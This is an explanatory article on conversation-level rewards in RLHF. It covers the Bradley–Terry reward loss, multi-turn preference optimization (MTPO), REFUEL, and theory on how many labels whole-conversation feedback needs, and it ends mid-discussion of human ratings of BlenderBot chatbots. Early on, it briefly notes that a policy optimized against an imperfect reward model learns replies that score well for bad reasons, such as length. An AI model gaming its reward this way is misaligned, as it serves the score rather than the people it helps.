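# Rewarding whole conversations: conversation-level reward models and preference data

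## What it means to reward a whole conversation

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, which makes it good at continuing a document but unreliable at answering questions. To turn it into an assistant, they train it further, partly on judgments of its output. A person or another program marks one piece of output as better than another, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the better kind. The piece of output has usually been a single reply, but whether a reply was any good may become clear only several messages later. Rewarding a whole conversation means training the model on how the exchange went, or on what a reply led to, and relying less on how the reply looked when it appeared.

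### Training on single replies

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earns higher rewards. Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers fit one to people's choices.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. In the last step, the first model answered 31,000 prompts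 that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. The preference step has kept the same basic form, although later recipes add many more rounds of training and a separate stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026.

The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing two replies to the same prompt and a record of which one the labeller judged better. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs. Some labelling interfaces also let labellers rate how much better the preferred reply was, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which reply was preferred.

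A pair contains no scores, only a winner and a loser. To get from winners and losers to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model is itself a language model, with an added output layer that gives a single number for a prompt and a reply. Fitting it means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently making this loss small on average over all the pairs:

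$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one.

Suppose a labeller preferred A to B, and a half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The difference is 1, which gives a predicted chance of 0.73 for the labeller's choice and a loss of 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the predicted chance would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The pressure to move the scores apart equals one minus the predicted chance, so it is nearly three times as strong when the model ranks the pair wrongly (0.73 against 0.27). Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, and a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

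With the reward model in hand, developers turn to the policy. That is the reinforcement-learning name for the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

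The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, a policy trained to maximize its scores without this penalty tends to produce replies that score well for bad reasons, such as length. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs.

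In the set-up described so far, each episode has only one step. Ouyang and colleagues call theirs a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines. The policy receives a prompt and replies, the reward model gives the reply a numerical score, and the episode ends. The prompt may contain a long earlier conversation, but the reply has no influence on the next prompt. Lambert lists this lack of transitions between states among the main differences from ordinary reinforcement learning.

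### What a second turn changes

From here on, a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and a score for a turn is a score for the reply. When a conversation continues past the first turn, the user writes the next prompt. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) treats the user's messages as text that arrives between the policy's replies and that the policy can influence but not choose.

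In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish static tests from interactive ones. In a static test the transcript is fixed. A model might have to write the fifth reply in a conversation where another model wrote the first four, and its reply does not affect what comes later. In an interactive test the next user message depends on the model's last reply. Only this kind of test exposes a model to the results of its own earlier choices. The quantity to maximise then becomes the expected reward of the whole conversation, averaged over the ways users might respond. The same expectation calculated from a point partway through, for a given policy, is called the value at that point.

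A reply can look good on its own without helping the conversation succeed. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who wants help writing an engaging article. The assistant drafts an introduction and then a conclusion as the user requests them, and each is fine in isolation, but the parts don't fit together and the article fails. Adding up the high scores for each reply would have missed this failure. A reply can also look bad but help later. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a seller's high opening price seems like a mistake but is part of a strategy that raises the final price. A more common example is a clarifying question, which gives the user nothing yet but may still be the best reply available.

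The Bradley–Terry calculation is the same for whole conversations as for single replies. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the same loss with two entire conversations in place of two replies, and scores of 2.0 and 1.0 still mean a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first. But two finished conversations may differ in every turn, including the user's, and the label doesn't show which reply made the difference, or whether one user, simulated or real, was just easier to please. Such pairs are also expensive to label, because a rater has to read both conversations to the end. According to *MUSIC*, this is why the widely used datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that are identical up to the last reply.

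If the two replies in each pair continue the same history, adding any constant to all the scores that follow a given history leaves the loss unchanged. These pairs therefore show which reply is better at that point, but not whether the conversation had been going well or badly.

### Unit, horizon and source

Researchers describe their rewards as "multi-turn", "session-level" or "long-term", and these words run together choices that a designer can make separately.

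The unit is the thing that receives the label. A turn-level label is a rating of one reply, or a choice between two replies to the same conversation so far. A conversation-level label is a rating of one finished conversation, or a choice between two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this granularity and describes a trade-off: labels on long stretches of behaviour give the rater more context, while labels on single steps are easier to learn from but tedious to provide. Some systems use both units. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the purchase at the end of a shopping session as a signal about the session, and the shopper's next message as a signal about the reply just before it. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes sales agents for which hand-written rules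 score every turn on repetition, length and tone, and a separate reward covers the session.

The horizon is how much of the later conversation a score depends on. It is separate from the unit, since a label on a single reply can depend on the reply alone or on what happened afterwards. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) designed a procedure in which the annotator answers the model's question, sees the model's next response, and only then labels the original reply. (In their experiments, simulated annotators did this.) The unit is still one reply, but the horizon is one exchange longer. A score that depends on how the conversation goes after the reply is a future-aware reward.

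The future has to come from somewhere, and logs are one place to find it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, pairs sellers' replies from matched points in recorded sales conversations, and prefers the reply after which the customer moved towards buying to the one after which the customer stalled or left. That is cheap and uses real customers, although a customer may leave for reasons that have nothing to do with the last message. The alternative is a user simulator, a language model that plays the user so that a conversation can continue without people. Wu and colleagues sample several simulated continuations of a reply, score each resulting conversation as a whole, and give the reply the average:

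$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^{*}(\text{history} + m_j + \text{future})\big]$$

where $m_j$ is the reply and $R^{*}$ the score for a conversation. Simulation costs computing time, so they cap the number of future turns. *CollabSciReM* (2026) applies the same construction to scientific conversations with a limit of four.

The last distinction is the source of the score. It may be a human rater or an LLM judge, which is a language model that developers prompt to rate or compare replies or conversations. An outcome reward comes from the result of the task, such as a sale price or a solved exercise. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses something similar, a prediction of whether the student will answer the tutor's next question correctly. The score may also come from users' behaviour, usually as implicit feedback, which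 means signs of satisfaction or annoyance in what users do or write next, rather than ratings they were asked to give. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation, or will retry the message to get a different one.

The table gives one example for each combination in use.

| Source | One reply, judged as it stands | One reply, judged by what follows | A finished conversation |
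|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Labellers for Ouyang and colleagues rank answers to one prompt | In the scheme of Zhang, Knox and Choi, annotators label a question after seeing where it led | In an early interface that Lambert reproduces, labellers can rate the overall quality of a chat |
| LLM judge | A prompt that Lambert reprints has a model pick the better of two answers | Wu and colleagues have a model grade simulated continuations for engagement | Lang and colleagues compare whole lessons against a written account of effective teaching |
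| Task result | In maths data that Lambert describes, a correct answer beats a wrong one | A tutor's reply earns credit if the student is likely to get the next question right | For a simulated car dealer, Lang and colleagues use the sale price |
| User behaviour | A chatbot user retries a message | Tannenbaum checks whether the customer then moved towards a purchase | Zhang, Mao and colleagues check whether the session ended in a purchase |

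Finished conversations get only one column because they already include their consequences, except those that come after the end, such as the buyer returning the goods a week later. The rows are not fully separate. A purchase could go in either of the two bottom rows, because it is both something the user does and the result the shop wanted. Wu and colleagues also combine sources in a single score, adding a measure of task success to the judge's grade and subtracting a penalty for length.

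A score for a finished conversation doesn't show how much each turn contributed to the result. Working that out is called credit assignment. A crude method is to give every turn the same credit. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns agents that search for information over many steps, describes the main alternative, which is to estimate the chance of success before and after each step and credit the step with the change. A reply that raises the chance from 40% to 60% gets a credit of 0.2, whatever happens later.

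### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research help show which of these choices work. Formal analysis proves what a training method would achieve under stated assumptions about users and preferences. In rating experiments, people judge the same conversations turn by turn and as wholes, which shows whether the two procedures lead to the same conclusion. Agreement studies test whether there is a stable judgment to learn at all. They measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often raters give the same item the same label, usually corrected for chance agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

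Dataset audits show what labels exist, what unit they apply to, and who provided them. In training experiments, researchers change the reward, keep the rest of the set-up as constant as they can, and measure whether the resulting policy does better, often with simulated users in place of people. Benchmarks test the reward model on its own, by checking whether it scores the better conversation higher when the ranking is already known. Logs of deployed systems record people using them for their own purposes, and can show what those users do after a given kind of reply. But researchers often can't tell from the log alone whether a user who stopped replying was satisfied or had given up.

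## Formal analysis of preferences between whole conversations, and its first test

Lang and colleagues, mostly from Google, analyzed how the training problem changes when the only labels are choices between two finished conversations. They stated the problem formally and proved that their algorithm, MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), solves it. Earlier methods of the same family had proofs only for single-turn problems. The team then tested MTPO on small language models with simulated users.

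### An ambiguous request

One of their arguments for conversation-level labels is about clarifying questions. When a request leaves out something the chatbot needs to know, a rater choosing between a direct answer and a clarifying question can't see how the user would reply or what the chatbot would do with the reply.

In an invented example, answering at once succeeds 50% of the time and asking a question first succeeds 90% of the time. Raters who see only the two replies still prefer the immediate answer in 70% of pairs, because it at least contains some information, so their preferences favor the strategy that fails more often.

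Raters now compare finished conversations, preferring whichever one succeeded and tossing a coin when both succeeded or both failed. Asking succeeds where answering fails in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of pairs. The two tie in another 50%, and asking wins half of those, for a total of 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of asking. Turn-level labels gave a gap of the same size in favor of answering.

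Collecting more turn-level labels wouldn't help, because the reward model would still learn the wrong sign, only with more confidence. Raters would need to see the next few messages, and Zhang, Knox and Choi's scheme lets them do so without comparing whole conversations.

The reversal also depends on how raters handle ties. If they give every tie to the shorter conversation, the direct answer wins 55% of pairs, even though it fails five times as often. Because comparisons don't measure the size of the difference, a frequent slight annoyance can affect the result more than a serious but less frequent failure.

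### Conversations as a decision process

Lang and colleagues model a conversation as a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning for a series of choices with uncertain results. It consists of states, actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Here the state $x_h$ is the whole conversation up to turn $h$, and the action $y_h$ is the assistant's reply. The user's next message is random, and adding the reply and this message to $x_h$ gives $x_{h+1}$. After $H$ turns, the final state $x_{H+1}$ is the complete transcript.

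Raters compare final states and nothing else. For two finished conversations that began with the same prompt, $P(x_{H+1} \succ x'_{H+1})$ is the chance that a rater prefers the first. The theory asks little of this function beyond symmetry: the chance of preferring the first and the chance of preferring the second must add up to one. Averaging over the conversations that two policies would hold gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the chance that a conversation by $\pi$ beats one by $\pi'$. The aim is then

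$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Both players here follow the same policy, and no rival wins more than half of its comparisons with that policy.

This aim does not require the Bradley–Terry model, whose scores rank all conversations in a single order that raters' preferences may not follow. Suppose raters prefer brief lessons to chatty ones, chatty ones to thorough ones, and thorough ones to brief ones, each time by 60% to 40%. No set of three scores can represent those preferences. But a policy that picks each style a third of the time wins half of its comparisons with any of them, so it is the equilibrium. Optimizing for comparisons can still produce a policy that often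 fails at its task. If raters break ties in favor of the shorter conversation, the equilibrium policy answers every ambiguous request immediately and fails half the time.

As in ordinary RLHF, the full objective includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Lang and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. They also prove that the penalty for a whole conversation is the sum of the penalties at its turns, which lets the algorithm work on one turn at a time. The later *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) uses the same idea of a two-player game without fixed scores and gives a different algorithm with its own convergence guarantee.

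### Scoring one reply by whole-conversation preferences

A policy still has to choose its replies one by one, so the method needs a number for each reply. In reinforcement learning that number comes from a Q-function, which gives the reward to expect after taking a certain action in a certain state and then following a given policy. With no reward to add up, Lang and colleagues use the chance of being preferred:

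$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{h'=h}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[x_{h'}] \;\Big|\; x_h, y_h\Big]$$

To calculate it, we add the reply $y_h$ to the conversation $x_h$, let $\pi$ finish the conversation, and find how often raters would prefer the result to a conversation by $\pi'$. We then subtract the penalty for the remaining turns.

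The comparison policy $\pi'$ holds its own conversation from the first message instead of taking over at turn $h$, so the best policy has to beat conversations that never passed through the current state. Lang and colleagues admit that this setup looks peculiar. Suppose one opening reply leads to a bored student and another to an interested one, and that lessons with the bored student beat a typical lesson 30% of the time, against 60% with the interested one. If the comparison policy started from the same point, it would face the same student, and the current policy would break even against itself in both cases. Both situations would then have a value of 50%, and the better opening would earn no credit. Starting the comparison policy from the first message preserves the difference between 30% and 60%.

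A further lemma shows that the difference between two policies' win rates against any third policy is a sum over turns of differences in this Q-function, apart from the penalty terms. A policy that improves its replies at each turn, as measured by the Q-function, is therefore more likely to win the comparison of whole conversations.

### The update rule and its guarantee

MTPO starts from the reference model and lets the policy compete against itself. At iteration $t$ it changes the probability of every reply in every state by the rule

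$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h \mid x_h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x_h)^{\beta\eta_t}\; \pi_t(y_h \mid x_h)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\; e^{\eta_t Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(x_h,\,y_h)}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. The first two factors blend the starting model with the current policy, and the last one raises the probability of replies that lead to conversations preferred over the policy's own typical ones.

In the ambiguous request example, a starting model that asks a question 20% of the time succeeds in 58% of its conversations. With ties split evenly, a successful conversation therefore beats a typical one 71% of the time, and a failed one does so 21% of the time. Without the penalty, Q is 0.66 for asking and 0.46 for answering. One update with a step size of 1 raises the chance of asking from 20% to about 23%. Repeated updates converge to a model in which each reply's probability is proportional to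 $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{Q/\beta}$. That model asks 65% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and practically always with $\beta = 0.01$.

The main theorem bounds the distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. With step sizes $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*} \,\|\, \pi_t) \le \frac{32\,H\,B^2}{\beta^2\,(t+1)}$$

where $B$ is a limit on the size of the Q-values. The distance shrinks at least in proportion to the number of iterations, and the guarantee covers the latest policy itself, while many results about games cover only an average over all the policies along the way.

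The bound gives little information about speed. With ten turns, $\beta = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, it is 64 after 50,000 iterations, the length of the experimental training runs. This is looser than the bound from another lemma in the same work, which puts the starting model within $1/(2\beta) = 50$ of the equilibrium before any training. The theorem also assumes exact Q-values for every possible transcript. In the experiments, a second network estimated these values from sampled conversations, and the researchers dropped the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. So only experiments can show whether the practical version gets close to the equilibrium that the theorem proves the idealised procedure reaches.

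### Education Dialogue

For the main test, Lang and colleagues built a simulated classroom called Education Dialogue. They prompted Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, to write lessons in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student prefers one way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, and may turn rude, anxious or bored if taught another way. The teacher doesn't know the preference at the start. The team then trained two models from T5, an older Google family of language models, on these lessons, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. The models had 770 million and 3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

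Gemini also supplied the labels, by comparing pairs of finished lessons against a short description of good teaching that mentions clarity, enthusiasm and students who feel free to ask questions and disagree. The description explicitly concerns qualities other than whether the student understood the topic. The labels therefore judge whole conversations but are not outcome rewards, and a teacher could score well even if the student learned nothing.

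The researchers trained teachers on these labels in two ways. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to finished lessons. MTPO uses a model that reads two finished lessons and predicts which one the judge would prefer. A variant, MTPO-τ, replaces the current policy in self-play with a blend of that policy and the starting model.

Two baselines used turn-level choices between teacher replies. For the first, the judge read both replies and predicted which would lead to the better lesson. For the second, the researchers completed the lesson from each reply, and the judge compared the finished lessons using the same prompt as in the conversation-level methods. For each kind of label, they trained one teacher with RLHF and another with Nash-MD, the single-turn method that MTPO extends.

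Flan-T5 XL, a cheaper judge, then compared 1,600 lessons for each pair of teachers, with three training runs per method. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the teacher in each row won.

| Teacher | Against the starting model | Against RLHF on predicted effects | Against RLHF on continued lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on predicted effects | 83.6 | – | 51.5 |
| RLHF on continued lessons | 80.3 | 48.5 | – |
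| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | 60.1 | 59.2 |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 60.8 | 60.4 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 64.6 | 63.4 |

All three conversation-level methods beat both RLHF baselines head to head. The Nash-MD baselines did worse than the RLHF baselines, winning only 65% and 68% of comparisons with the starting model. MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 59% of comparisons.

The first column complicates the ranking, because multi-turn RLHF beat the starting model less often than either turn-level RLHF teacher did. If each teacher had a single Bradley–Terry score, results against the starting model would predict that multi-turn RLHF wins 42% of comparisons with the first baseline, but it won 60%. Results for that pairing varied by about six points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A single score per teacher can't describe these results, which gives some support to dropping scores. It also means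 that the choice of opponent can decide which method looks better.

Gemini Ultra also judged part of the comparison, on 1,000 lessons per pairing. With the 770-million-parameter models, multi-turn RLHF won only 54.8% of comparisons with the first baseline, and MTPO-τ won 72.3%. With the 3-billion-parameter models, multi-turn RLHF won 82% and MTPO-τ won about 93% to 95% (the two published entries for MTPO-τ disagree). The advantage was larger for the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gemini did not judge the baseline trained on continued lessons, so the evidence on that baseline comes only from Flan-T5.

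The second baseline's labels already took the rest of the lesson into account, so the judge didn't have to guess the consequences of a reply. By the argument from the ambiguous request, this baseline should have done much better than the first, but it won only 48.5% of their comparisons, which is no improvement.

Lang and colleagues offer three conjectures about why the turn-level teachers lost. The first is that the effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to learn, so reward models trained on labels of that effect are inaccurate. Nash-MD would then do worst because it optimizes further against the inaccurate model, while RLHF stays nearer to the starting point. This fits the results, and it could apply even to labels from continued lessons, because much else happens between a reply and the end of a lesson.

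Another conjecture is that the labels go out of date. A continued lesson shows what a reply leads to when the original teacher finishes it. If that teacher asks good questions but ignores the answers, questions will earn no advantage in the labels, even after training has produced a teacher who could use the answers. Finally, turn-level labels compare only replies to the same conversation so far, so they never compare quite different lines of teaching.

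The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the winning teachers differed from the losing ones in two ways. They used different labels, and they learned from whole lessons that the current policy had just produced, with a value estimate at every turn. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that no human raters took part. They define the goal as matching Gemini's preferences, and they list the small models and prompted environments as limitations. The theory also assumes that the judge's preferences are stable, meaning that each of two final transcripts always has the same chance of beating the other, whichever one the judge reads first. The labelling prompt asks the judge to ignore the order, but that doesn't guarantee it will. Agreement studies can test whether people have stable preferences between long conversations.

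### Car Dealer

The second test used Car Dealer, a task from the multi-turn collection LMRL-Gym, in which a salesperson tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. A Flan-T5 model extracts the price from the transcript, which gives a number to check results against. The researchers generated preferences by putting the prices of two conversations into the Bradley–Terry formula, so in this test the preferences follow from scores by construction.

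Ordinary reinforcement learning with the price as its reward averaged 58.4 on the benchmark's price scale, and MTPO averaged 57.1 when it received exact preference probabilities. When trained on a fixed set of recorded preferences, multi-turn RLHF averaged 53.2 and MTPO averaged 58.6. Each average covers five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 or ±0.3.

Comparisons between finished sales were thus nearly as useful as the prices, which is encouraging for tasks where nobody can specify a numerical reward. MTPO's lead over RLHF is harder to explain, since a Bradley–Terry reward model was exactly the right kind of model for these data. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better to new conversations. But MTPO also scored higher with a learned approximation of the preferences (58.6) than with the exact ones (57.1), and more information alone can't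 explain that. Differences of a point or two in this table probably reflect details of training as much as the form of the labels.

### Keeping the continuations up to date

REFUEL, a related method from *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem of outdated labels. Like RLHF, it starts from a score for a finished conversation, and it uses that score to compare replies in the middle. The current policy talks to a user simulator up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two alternative replies there, and finishes the conversation from each, with simulated continuations like those in CollabLLM. On average, the difference between the two final scores equals the difference between the Q-values of the two replies.

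One pair of continuations is a noisy measurement. For the ambiguous request, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the true difference in favour of asking is 0.4. A single pair would show a difference of 1 in 45% of cases, 0 in 50%, and −1 in the remaining 5%. REFUEL averages over many such pairs by fitting the policy directly to the differences. It minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(z) - r(z')\big]\right)^2$$

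where $z$ and $z'$ are the two finished conversations. If reply $y$ led to the higher score, the new policy must raise its probability relative to $y'$. The next round uses new conversations by the new policy. Gao and colleagues prove that the result comes close to any policy whose conversations the training data cover, provided that this fit is accurate.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model playing the user, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with those of the original 8-billion model on 500 test prompts. Some of their baselines isolate the effect of the conversation history. They used three algorithms to train the policy to write only the last reply, once in conversations from an existing dataset and once in conversations the current policy had held itself. The policy wrote the candidate replies in both cases. Switching to its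 own conversations raised the average win rate by 3.7, 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points for the three algorithms. This suggests that turn-level methods do worse partly when they train on conversations the model would never have.

REFUEL's win rate averaged 56.6% after two rounds, against 54.2% for the closest baseline, which also continues the conversation to its end after each of the two replies but starts from conversations in the dataset. At the fifth turn, the win rates were 58.6% and 54.6%. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so this lead may be partly noise. More strikingly, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 70.4% at the first turn to 55.4% at the fifth, while that of the small model trained with REFUEL rose from 55.2% to 58.6%.

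### How many labels conversation-level training needs

A conversation-level label is a single judgment on many replies, so one would expect to need far more of them. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 partly confirms this. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed dataset that gives only a total score for each sequence of steps. Their procedure looks for step scores that add up to the recorded totals, then uses them in any ordinary algorithm. They prove that the extra data this requires grows only as a power of the number of steps, and they extend the result to Bradley–Terry preferences between whole sequences.

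The result depends on coverage, meaning how often the dataset contains the situations that the improved policy will meet. If a situation is "the student is confused about fractions", many conversations include it, and coverage is easy. But if the situation is the entire transcript, as it is for Lang and colleagues, it belongs to only one conversation. If the improved policy is twice as likely as the policy that produced the data to choose the right reply at each of ten turns, it is 1,024 times as likely to produce the ideal conversation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for language models that treat each word as a step. Their reassuring result therefore applies to conversations only if a shorter summary of the transcript is enough to predict what comes next.

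Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much more data a learner needs when it gets one label per sequence instead of one per step. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best total, with each step worth up to one point and good coverage, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ sequences with one label each, or $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with a label on every step. For ten-turn conversations, one label per conversation therefore requires roughly ten times as many conversations, but about the same total number of labels. Preferences between whole sequences scale in the same way, apart from constants that depend on how informative the comparisons are.

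This comparison makes turn-level labels look better than they are, because it assumes that they measure each step's true contribution to the total. In the ambiguous request they measure something else, so no number of them would be enough.

The scaling also assumes that a conversation's worth is the sum of its turns. Ren and Xie prove that if a conversation succeeds only when every turn is right, the number of conversations a learner needs can double with each added turn. In their worst case, it needs at least 256 conversations for ten turns and more than 260,000 for twenty, because almost every recorded conversation fails and the labels therefore carry almost no information. This problem would not arise with a starting model that gets each turn right 90% of the time, since it would get all ten turns right in 35% of conversations.

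Labels that pass through the logistic function also make learning harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each sequence of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments with one label each. More segments barely help when the label is the segment's total score, but when it is a thumbs up or down, the losses during learning grow with $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step. With ten steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, this factor is 148 for one label per sequence, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten. The logistic function is nearly flat at its ends, so a long and mostly good conversation gets a thumbs up whether or not one of its replies was poor. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same exponential dependence in its bound for a broader class of problems.

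Bradley–Terry preferences have the same weakness. If one conversation scores five points higher than another, raters choose it 99.3% of the time, and the rate would be nearly the same if the gap were four or six points. Pairs of conversations of similar quality are therefore more informative than pairs of very different quality.

All of these requirements change when the learner can hold new conversations during training. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from final results alone under similar coverage assumptions, and extend it to preferences. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward if the learner sees only final results, but roughly quadratically if it sees step-by-step rewards. Their algorithm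 keeps revising its estimates of the reward and the value together. They show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, can fail however many samples the learner collects, because the policy may never visit the situations that would reveal the model's mistakes.

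## Experiments that compare rating each turn with rating the whole conversation

The labels in Education Dialogue came from an AI judge, so that experiment couldn't show whether people reach different conclusions when judging single replies than when judging whole conversations. Several teams have collected both kinds of label from people. Most were comparing chatbots rather than training one, but reward models learn from the same kind of judgment.

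### Five ways to compare the same chatbots

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried five rating procedures on four BlenderBot chatbots, which Facebook's AI laboratory had built for open-ended chat. Crowdworkers played an assigned character and talked to a bot until each side had written six messages.

In two of the procedures, the worker talked to one bot and rated each turn by marking the reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or none of these. At the end, the worker rated the whole conversation by scoring the bot from 1 to 5 on similar questions. In a third procedure, two bots answered every message, the worker chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. In the remaining two, workers read a pair of finished conversations, either between a bot and a person or between a bot and a copy of itself, and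 chose the better speaker.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the largest BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters, won against each of three alternatives. The first was the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens (roughly, word pieces). The second had only 90 million parameters. The third was as large as the largest BlenderBot but was trained only on Reddit posts, without the later fine-tuning on dialogue.

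| Opponent and question | Choice at each turn | Choice between chats with people | Choice between self-chats | Rating of each turn | Rating of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies: preferred | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| Shorter replies: more human | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| Shorter replies: more interesting | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Smaller model: preferred | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
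| Smaller model: more human | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| Smaller model: more interesting | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| No dialogue fine-tuning: preferred | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| No dialogue fine-tuning: more human | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
| No dialogue fine-tuning: more interesting | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

No single procedure was best at telling the bots apart in every comparison. Choosing between whole conversations worked best when the bots differed in reply length, rating the finished conversation when they differed in model size, and choosing at each turn when one of them lacked dialogue training. Smith and colleagues expected the largest BlenderBot to be the better model, so they counted the procedure that gave it the highest win rate as the best. They had no independent measure of quality, so a procedure biased towards this bot would also have seemed better at telling the bots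 apart.

Choosing at each turn and choosing between whole conversations took similar amounts of workers' time, averaging 5.73 and 6.03 hours respectively for each pair of bots and each question. The single-bot ratings took 4.39 hours per bot, or about 8.8 hours for two, but that time covered ratings of both turns and whole conversations on all three questions.

### Incoherent replies and subtler differences

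On preference, the fine-tuned model had a win rate of 93% over the Reddit model when raters chose at each turn, and 70% when they chose between whole chats with people. Part of this gap comes from how Smith and colleagues calculated the 93%. They dropped the first turn and gave each conversation to the bot that won most of the other five. The fine-tuned model won only 82% of the individual choices. If those choices were independent, taking the majority of five would turn 82% into 96%, so this method can easily produce a figure as high as 93%. Counting individual choices instead cuts the gap from 23 points to 12.

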